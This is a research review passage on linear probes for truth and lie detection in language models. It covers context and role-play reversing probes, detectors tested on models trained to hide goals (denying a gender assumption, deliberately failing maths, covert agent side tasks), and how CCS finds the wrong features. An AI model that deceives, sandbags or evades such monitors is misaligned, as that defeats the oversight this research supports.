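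A probe fitted to isolated statements assumes that true and false ones still differ along the same direction when other text comes before them. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure whether they do. For each statement, they told a model either to support or to refute it, and took the activation just before it began its reply. Subtracting the activation for the false reply from the one for the true reply gives a truth vector v for that statement. They computed v with and without a relevant passage in the prompt and compared the two by angle and by squared length:

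θ = arccos( v_with·v_without / (‖v_with‖ ‖v_without‖) )

relative magnitude = ‖v_with‖² / ‖v_without‖²

How well a fixed probe still works depends on the angle of rotation. If the vector separating true from false statements keeps its length, a 60° rotation halves the separation along the old direction. At 90° the separation disappears, and beyond that the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

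In all four models, the two vectors were almost perpendicular in early layers, and the angle between them shrank considerably in the middle layers. In later layers, the angle either stayed about the same or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it. Context also usually lengthened the vector. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the relative magnitude was between 1.01 and 1.34 on all eight datasets, though the other models sometimes had values below 1.

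Adarsh and colleagues also compared relevant passages with random text. In the two larger models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters, relevant passages generally rotated the vector more than random text did. In the two smaller models, with 3 and 4 billion, relevant passages mainly lengthened it. They suggest that a wider model has more room to represent different contexts as different directions. But the four models come from four different families, so other differences between them could be responsible.

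A more basic problem with calling these truth vectors is that their angle and relative magnitude don't depend on which statements are true. If we swapped the labels "true" and "false" for a statement, both of its vectors would change sign, but the two measures would stay the same. They describe how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, which may or may not be how context changes the representation of truth.

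### Conversations that reverse the probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a probe whose score depends on the facts. They gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, yes/no questions, each answered once with "Yes" and once with "No", and fitted a logistic regression to the activation at the answer. They measured a margin, which is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, summed over a set of questions. A negative margin means the probe scores the wrong answers higher overall.

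The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The probe's margin on other science questions then turned negative. A probe trained only on ordinary questions may have been detecting whichever answer is expected, so the researchers added opposite-day questions, labelled according to the real facts, to the probe's training data.

Even this probe reversed in longer conversations. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After each conversation, the margin was still positive for general science questions but negative for questions about the topic. The answers of the 27-billion-parameter model changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, it got 95% of the general questions right, compared with 99% before, but its accuracy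 on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%. (The "right" answers about consciousness are more debatable.)

Several results suggest that the probe follows the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin. After the chakra conversation, the model criticised its earlier replies in one more exchange, and the margin moved much of the way back but remained negative.

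Of these studies, only the one by Lampinen and colleagues compares several sizes of the same model generation on a change of context. The margin reversed in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models but hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter model. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the smallest model may be worse at following a long conversation. If so, larger models are more sensitive to context because they are more capable, and a fixed truth probe may become less reliable as models grow.

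A probe that reverses together with the model's answers is of little use for monitoring, because it starts to label a falsehood as true just when the model starts to state it. The effect of steering can also reverse. An intervention that pushed the model towards "yes" with no prior conversation pushed it towards "no" on the chakra questions after a conversation.

### Falsehoods told in character

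von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined role-play more systematically. They used 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They put yes/no questions to three models, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, and collected 8,916 replies. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it.

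They tested eight probes from earlier work, adapting one to a chat format. In the basic test, the instructions at the start of the prompt reveal whether a reply is true, because all the false replies follow a description of a character and all the true ones follow "You are a helpful assistant." They therefore built a second version in which both true and false replies follow the character's description.

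Three more tests set truth against one other property each:

- **Likelihood:** a game awards points for wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to answer either way.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]".

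The table gives the AUROCs for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data of the probe | In character or as assistant | Both in character | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "be honest" or "be dishonest" | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
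| Facts after "be honest" or "be untruthful" | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
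| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most earlier probes do well in the first column, but some relied on the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe falls from 0.90 to 0.33 when both replies follow the same description. Nearly all the earlier probes fail the compliance test, scoring a wrong sum in the right brackets above a correct sum without them. The "Are you being deceptive?" probe passes that test, but it ranks true replies below false ones in two other tests.

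The new probe uses the same simple statements about cities and Spanish words as the first two, along with statements about chemical symbols. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with instructions to answer incorrectly, and labelled the replies by whether they were factually true. Much of the improvement over the first row came from reading the activation at the marker that ends the reply instead of at the last token of the statement. This change raised the first score from 0.63 to 0.90 without new training data.

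The perfect scores in the last three columns are expected because the researchers chose the training data to break these particular links. The scores on the characters are more impressive because the probe was trained without examples of role-play. They were also high in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, ranging from 0.90 to 0.99. Fictional worlds were the hardest. For a wizard from the world of Harry Potter, the score in Gemma 3 fell to 0.69 when both replies followed the character's description.

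The Gemma results also show that the list of misleading cues is incomplete. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.17 when both replies were in character. The study includes only one size from each model generation, so it can't show whether larger models are more prone to these problems.

### Misleading cues or a missed signal?

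These failures could mean that the probes learned cues that merely accompany truth, or that the models have a general truth signal that narrow training data failed to isolate. Both can be correct, because a model may represent truth even if the training data doesn't separate it from other cues. Probes trained without "not" could fail on negated statements for the same reason. If every true reply in the training data is also obedient, the probe learns a mixture of truth and obedience. In the brackets test, truth and obedience conflict, so the probe ranks the replies in reverse if obedience has the greater weight. The model may still represent truth when the AUROC is near 0, because that score shows only that obedience outweighed truth in the probe.

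Training examples in which the true reply is disobedient make the probe give more weight to truth than to obedience. These examples also helped with characters absent from its training data, which is good evidence for a general signal. Wording can't explain all of the transfer between topics either. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons and tested it on their statements about what Spanish words mean. Its accuracy was 0.49, no better than guessing, whereas the probes on the two larger Llama-2 models had transferred almost perfectly.

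The conversations about chakras and consciousness are the main evidence against a stable signal. Lampinen and colleagues also trained their probe on questions with reversed answers, but it still failed on Gemma 3 27B, one of the models on which von Klinski and colleagues' probe worked. The two probes read different tokens, and von Klinski and colleagues tested single questions rather than long conversations. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether the model still distinguishes what it would say as an ordinary assistant from what it says in its role.

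The two explanations also imply different effects of model size. If larger models represent truth more clearly, a probe trained on balanced data should improve as models grow. But if they also represent obedience and the current role more clearly, a narrowly trained probe could get worse. Testing both kinds of probe on every size of one model family would separate these effects.

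## Are the lies of larger models easier to detect from their activations?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), AISI's report on lie detection, gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes the sky is blue. But if the training changed its belief, or if it produces the sentence by reflex, without any internal sense of saying something false, then a lie detector is correct to find nothing.

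Researchers therefore have to establish what a model believes before they test a lie detector on it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept three kinds of evidence in *Telling FIBS*. The conversation may contain the fact, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. The model may give one answer when it has no reason to lie and a different one under pressure. Or its training may have required the belief, as with well-known facts or a goal that researchers trained into the model.

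Each kind of evidence can be unreliable. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a test that asks a model multiple-choice questions about biosecurity and cybersecurity in a harmful context. If the model answers correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly in the harmful one, researchers count the wrong answer as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers of Llama 3.3 70B on this test, and its judgments differed from 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. They also point out that proving a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they could already expose another way.

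Checking what a model believes is especially important when comparing models of different sizes, because smaller models make more factual mistakes. If every false answer counts as a lie, more of a small model's "lies" will be mistakes, and a lie detector will do worse on that model even if its real lies are just as easy to detect.

### From 1.5 to 14 billion parameters

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Four were Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two were versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. A linear probe on the last token of each argument classified the argument as deceptive or not. It did no better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models. Its accuracy was between 70% and 80% on the larger Qwen models and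 more than 90% on the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

This apparently strong effect of size may partly reflect differences in the arguments. An automatic check classified 66.5% of the responses from the smallest Qwen model as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but they took the right answers from the benchmark. A model with 1.5 billion parameters probably doesn't know many of those answers, and when it doesn't, its argument for a wrong answer isn't a lie. Boxo and colleagues also doubt that writing a bad argument on request is true deception.

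They also repeatedly erased linearly decodable signs of deception. Removing all of them took about 20 rounds for the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 for the 14-billion-parameter model. They concluded that larger models have more directions related to deception. But the larger model's activations have 2.5 times as many dimensions, so it may just spread the same signal over more directions.

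### Thirty-one models

Cooney and colleagues covered a much wider range. They also checked which trivia questions each model could answer, by first asking them under a neutral prompt and keeping only those it answered correctly. Then they asked each remaining question twice, once after a prompt that encouraged honesty and once after one that encouraged lying. They used 64 prompts of each kind, with motives that included pressure, role-play and direct instruction.

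They tested two activation probes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the first, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. The second, a follow-up probe, reads the activation where the model answers "yes" or "no" to the question "did you lie in the last message?"

Two other detectors used no activations. One measured how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no" to 50 unrelated questions after its reply. The other was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript, including any written reasoning, and judged whether the model had lied.

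All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Their rank correlations with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, were between 0.41 and 0.71. But models that score higher on this index aren't always larger. For example, a Qwen 3.5 model with 4 billion parameters ranks above Llama 3.3 70B.

The table shows the two probes' results within model families. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest replies classified as honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

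| Family | Parameters, in billions | Instruction probe | Follow-up probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 4, 8, 14, 30, 32 | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.82, 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 4, 27, 35, 122 | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 | 12, 27 | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.68 |
| gpt-oss | 20, 120 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.72 |

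The instruction probe did worst on the smallest model in four of the five families, but it did best on the largest in only three. The follow-up probe did best on the largest model in only one family. The instruction probe's score for the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 0.64 in Qwen 3 to 0.89 in Qwen 3.5, a bigger gain than any increase in size produced within a family. The same probe scored only 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters. Lies therefore became easier to detect in newer models, and size explains only part of this.

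The two detectors that didn't use activations also improved, so the trend isn't specific to activations. One of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored about 0.6 on the Gemma 3 models and 0.98 on the strongest models from GLM, another open family. This is partly because newer models write out their reasoning, where a lie is often obvious. More capable models may also lie more consistently when a prompt encourages it, which would help any detector.

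These scores depend on where researchers set the cut-off between lies and honest replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of lies in role-playing scenarios with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code set the cut-off from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

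### The lie or the instruction to lie?

In the test with 31 models, every lie followed a prompt that encouraged lying and every honest answer followed one that encouraged honesty. A probe can therefore get a high score by detecting which kind of prompt the model received, even if the model doesn't represent its own answer as a lie. The first of von Klinski and colleagues' role-play tests has the same problem.

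In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) gave four sizes of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) 1,000 factual questions, with instructions to answer either truthfully or falsely. A logistic regression probe on the last token of the answer separated truthful from false answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. A classifier given only the words of the answers scored between 0.48 and 0.56, so the probe wasn't relying on the choice of words.

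But in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model may not have lied at all, because it gave the right answer despite the instruction. Kumar scored these failed lies separately in two of the models:

| Compared with honest answers | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful lies | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Failed lies | 0.999 | 0.998 |

When the prompt had asked for a lie, the probe flagged correct answers as often as false ones. Kumar concludes that the probe detects either the instruction to lie or an intention to deceive, and considers the instruction more likely.

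The result doesn't rule out that the probe also detects lies. Suppose the first number in an activation is +1 after an instruction to lie and −1 after an instruction to be honest, and the second is +1 for a false answer and −1 for a correct one. Honest answers are then at (−1, −1), successful lies at (1, 1) and failed lies at (1, −1). A probe with weights (2, 1) uses both numbers and gives these scores of −3, 3 and 1. It separates both kinds of lie from honest answers perfectly, but so does a probe that uses only the first number. Telling these probes apart requires comparing successful lies with failed ones, which follow the same instruction.

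Larger models are better at following instructions. If they also represent instructions more clearly, a probe can improve with size even if the lies themselves are no easier to detect. Kumar's full probes were too close to perfect to show such a trend. Probes limited to the five largest principal components scored 0.908 in the 1B model, 0.981 in the 4B, 0.938 in the 12B and 0.990 in the 27B. The contrast between the two kinds of prompt may therefore be more prominent in larger models, though it doesn't grow steadily.

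Kumar also argues that no single direction can represent deception, because the largest component alone scored only 0.61 to 0.80. That doesn't follow, because the weights of the full logistic regression probe are also a single direction, and that probe scored almost perfectly on the same kind of data. The low scores only show that the probe's direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most.

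### Lies in eight styles

Kumar next asked the models to answer in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and Shakespeare, and ran the original probe on the answers. Its average AUROC was 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in the 4B, 0.609 in the 12B and 0.485 in the 27B. The probe did no better than chance on the largest model, although it had been almost perfect on that model's ordinary answers. Kumar attributes this to larger models adopting a requested style more faithfully, which changes the features the probe had learned to use.

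In a second experiment with two of the models, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC for those four unseen styles in both experiments.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no styles in the training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no styles in the training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
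| Second experiment, four styles in the training data | 0.979 | 0.983 |

In the middle row, the 27B model's score had already risen from 0.485 to 0.921 before varied styles were added to the training data, and adding them raised it by only 0.062. This contradicts Kumar's conclusion that the decline with size was entirely due to narrow training data. Kumar attributes the difference between the two experiments to the second one's use of layer 34 of the 27B model instead of layer 27.

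Most of the apparent harm from size therefore came from the choice of layer. Kumar had first chosen a layer by its score on ordinary answers, which is a poor guide to which layer transfers best, as was also true for negated statements. In the second experiment, the two models scored about the same with and without varied training data, which leaves no evidence that lies are harder to detect in the larger one. However, even a probe that works in every style may be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

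Kumar also tested whether probes transfer between instructed falsehoods, deceptive role-play and answers that contradict what the model seems to believe. Averaged over the six combinations of training and test data, AUROC was 0.53 in the 1B model, 0.55 in the 4B, 0.58 in the 12B and 0.42 in the 27B. Kumar takes this as a sign that different kinds of deception become more distinct as models get larger. But the average rose slightly from 1B to 12B and fell only at 27B, partly because some of the 27B model's probes ranked the examples in reverse. The probe trained on role-play, for example, scored 0.22 on contradicted beliefs.

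### Models with hidden goals

A stricter test keeps the instructions the same for lies and honest answers. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide one thing each and to be honest about everything else. One kind of model assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Others make up academic citations or deliberately give wrong answers to maths questions in English. The researchers then asked each model about the behaviour it was hiding and about behaviours it didn't have. The model that assumes the user is a woman should lie when asked about the user's gender, but not when asked about the user's age or hair colour.

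To check that the models held these beliefs, Cooney and colleagues removed answers whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested some models on new tasks. For example, when a user wrote "I went to the bakery" and asked for a French translation, the model chose "allée", the form for a woman. The gender models based on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on their trained belief in 78% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%.

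The detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies from the same Qwen models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, hidden | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Fifty unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro scored 0.82, but it had access to the written reasoning that Cooney and colleagues used to check that the models were lying.

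The instruction probe has an AUROC of 0.75, so much of its failure comes from a cut-off that doesn't suit these models, as with the invented sentence about Bern.

Cooney and colleagues also put the gender secret in an ordinary Qwen model's prompt, without training the model. The instruction probe again had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, while the follow-up probe scored 0.85. The instruction probe's score is what one would expect if it mainly detects instructions, because the lies and the honest answers follow the same prompt. The training itself seems to have lowered the follow-up probe's score on the trained models.

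Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same hidden behaviours and one they added. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations in which the text usually reveals whether the last reply is false. On five of the eight models, their most complex probe separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models and 0.63 on the one that fails at maths. The test may have been somewhat easier, because they kept only lies that were also apparent from the model's written reasoning. Even so, the activations contained more information about these lies than the earlier probes had detected.

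The score on the maths model rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal until something reminds it. If so, its earlier denials were not lies, and the probe was right not to flag them. The example may also have helped more directly, by giving the model evidence about itself.

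All these models are versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters, so results from them can't show whether hidden goals are easier to detect in larger models. This gap is serious because researchers want lie detectors mainly for capable models that might hide their aims.

### Linear probes and more complex detectors

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared model sizes for prompted behaviour, using five Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 397 billion parameters, three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3, and Kimi K3. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, and in some runs they were also told to complete a hidden second task. The researchers then asked the model whether it had done anything the user didn't ask for. They filled in the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies.

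Almost every probe improved with model size in both Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3, and all of them did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Probe width can't explain all of the improvement. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and their hidden width doesn't always grow with their total size. The Qwen 3.5 models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters both have a hidden width of 4,096, so their linear probes have the same number of weights.

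Part of the improvement may simply be because the smallest model did not understand the question well enough for its activations to reflect the answer. Changing the wording of the question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on the 2-billion-parameter model, but by at most 0.06 on models with at least 9 billion parameters.

Linear probes worked about as well as more complex ones on most of the larger models, where the four kinds were within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3:

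| Probe | Activations it reads | Trainable weights | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Six layers at one token | 43,014 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network | Six layers at one token | 11.0 million | 0.94 |
| Averages and covariances | Six layers at all tokens of the question and reply | 5.5 million | 0.98 |
| Small transformer | Six layers at all tokens of the question and reply | 8.1 million | 0.98 |

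The linear detector averages the scores of six probes on different layers. The small neural network uses the same activations and does better, so some of the information at that token isn't linearly decodable. The last two probes do better still with fewer weights than the neural network, which suggests that it helps to use more tokens or to combine the layers before scoring them.

The largest Qwen and Nemotron models show no such gap, and Kimi K3 is the only model from its family in the study, so the results don't establish that the largest models need more complex detectors. Linear probes also did very well on another test, in which Chinese models gave false answers about politically sensitive topics. All four kinds of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

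More training data also helped. For the three largest models, the scores for detecting hidden tasks were still rising when the researchers used the full training set. But when Cooney and colleagues trained the instruction probe on more varied examples, its median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

### What does a probe add to asking the model?

The cheapest alternative to a probe is to ask the model whether it lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues turned the reply into a score by comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. After the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the self-report is

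log p(No) − log p(Yes)

This score can reveal a lie even if the model always denies lying. Suppose the probability of "No" is 0.1% after an honest answer and 5% after a lie. The model will nearly always answer "Yes", but the score rises from −6.9 to −2.9, which ranks the lie above the honest answer.

The self-report is a kind of linear probe, because the log odds between two next words are a weighted sum of the values in the final activation. The weights come from the model's vocabulary rather than from labelled lies. A probe that researchers fit can do better only if the activations contain relevant information that doesn't affect the choice between "Yes" and "No".

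The activations of small models often contain information that the models' answers don't reflect. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier judged statements much more accurately than OPT-6.7B itself did. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) gives a recent example unrelated to lying. A linear classifier on the activations of several smaller open models identified the larger of two numbers with more than 90% accuracy, yet even advanced models make mistakes when asked to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580.

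In more capable models, a probe can lose its advantage over asking the model itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected MMLU questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and counted it as a lie if the model switched. Afterwards they asked the model to report whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. On the smallest Qwen 3.5 model and two of the three Nemotron models, the most complex probe detected lies better than this self-report. From the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model upwards, both methods were close to perfect.

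This test may be too easy to separate the two methods in larger models. The lies and the honest answers came from the same prompt with the same hint, so a detector could succeed just by checking whether the answer matched the hint. But the self-report also did about as well as the probe on the eight models with hidden goals, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. These models had learned to deny their goals, but the probabilities behind their denials still revealed most of them.

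In the test with agents, on the largest Qwen, the largest Nemotron and Kimi K3, the best probe still detected more of the hidden tasks than the self-report did when both had a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A model's stated answer is less reliable than its probabilities, because some models confess to things they haven't done. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, and it admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. On 11 questions about deliberately doing badly in tests, Llama 3.1 8B made six false confessions, Llama 3.3 70B made three, and gpt-oss-20b made none. Larger Llama models may therefore report on themselves more accurately, but model family matters more than size. Deliberate pressure on a model can also mislead probes, so a low probe score doesn't prove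 honesty either.

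## Can probing find concepts that nobody thought to look for?

To fit a supervised probe, researchers have to think of a concept and label examples of it correctly, so these probes can't show them which concepts they have missed. Even a successful probe may only confirm how people already think about a subject. Linear probes on Othello-GPT worked poorly until researchers tried "mine" and "yours" as labels. An accurate latitude probe wouldn't reveal a mesh of reference points, even if the model used one to represent location.

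Labelling can be a problem even for a familiar concept such as truth. People most want truth probes for questions they can't answer themselves, but nobody can supply reliable labels for those questions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, point out that there is also no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows.

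### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It turns a question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and runs both through the model. The most obvious difference between the two activations comes from the last word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" text's activation, and does the same for "No".

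A linear probe then converts the two activations into p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the same for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could answer 0.5 to everything. For the pair about cats, some possible outputs give these losses:

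| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probability that cats are mammals is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the top row. The bottom row has the same loss but gives the opposite answer, at 0.15. CCS can therefore sort the questions into two groups, but it can't identify which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever assignment was more accurate, and described how statements joined by "and" could in principle be used to identify the "yes" group without labels.

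Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages exclude one of the six models, which had trained on most of the tasks. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They intended the wrong answers to mislead the model, but correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop.

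CCS could help with questions that nobody can answer, because it doesn't need labeled answers. But somebody still has to write the questions, so it wouldn't find a concept that nobody had thought to ask about.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes/no property of the questions can be. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property can be as irrelevant as containing the letter z. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has the loss

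[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

which is the lowest possible. They also proved that one can turn any probe into a classifier for any other property without changing its loss. For each question where the probe gives the wrong answer for the new property, one replaces p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The outputs 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the first term is still 0.01. This second proof uses a slightly different confidence term, which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

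The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe on a real model can produce such outputs. A direction that only encodes the presence of the letter z has the same value in both halves of a pair, but the probe's output has to flip between them. The activations would have to contain the product of two facts: whether the question has a z and whether the text ends in "Yes". We would need an experiment to find out whether a model computes this product.

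Farquhar and colleagues ran several tests on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one, the model read film reviews with "positive" or "negative" added as the verdict, followed by "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review. CCS probes should have separated good reviews from bad ones, but their accuracy fell to 50%, and many separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly instead. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

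In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the tone of the review. This doesn't prove that the model represents Alice's beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, the probe could be detecting whether the verdict repeats the word Alice used.

Another test used an opinion that the prompt never states for the text being classified. Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she never answers "company" because she dislikes capitalism. When the text was about a company, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the same wrong answer as Alice. The probes did relatively well on other topics.

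Logistic regression with labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the unsupervised methods found whatever was most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that CCS removes the most salient difference between the two texts by subtracting the averages, but that the next most salient difference may not be knowledge. The consistency requirement also seems to contribute little. Burns and colleagues ran PCA on the differences between the two activations of each pair, which ignores consistency, and got 70.1% accuracy, almost as much as with CCS.

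The problem was less severe in an instruction-tuned version of T5 with 11 billion parameters, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the probes tracked it. A model's training thus affects which features are prominent in its activations. In some models the right feature may well be the most prominent one, but researchers can't check this without labels.

In a 2022 essay, Burns suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the one for the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each set of beliefs can be consistent. Neither side says how many such features there are. If Farquhar and colleagues are right, larger models probably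 have more of them, because they can represent more points of view.

### Harmful statements in sixteen models

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They used pairs of harmful and safe statements, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and added "Yes" or "No" to each. A consistent probe shouldn't agree with both statements or reject both. They measure how far it does so with a contradiction index:

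p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, leaving 0.08 and 0.86 for "No", the index is about 0.20. If the "Yes" probabilities are instead 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77.

Some pairs consisted of a statement and the same statement with "not" added. Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average in the larger models. Switching between negated pairs and a mixed set that also included reworded pairs changed it by only 0.07. The probes therefore responded to the meaning of "not" and not just to an extra word.

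Larger models had many more layers at which a probe could separate harmful statements from safe ones:

| Accuracy of the probe | Layers in models under 2 billion parameters | Layers in models of 2 to 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.625 | 19% | 52.4% |
| At least 0.75 | 1.6% | 28% |

Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that these signals consolidate as models get larger. But all the larger models belong to the Llama 3 and Gemma families, while the smaller ones are older designs such as GPT-2 and DeBERTa, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of several years of progress in training. Instruction tuning also improved the scores, and more than half of the larger models had received instruction tuning or safety training.

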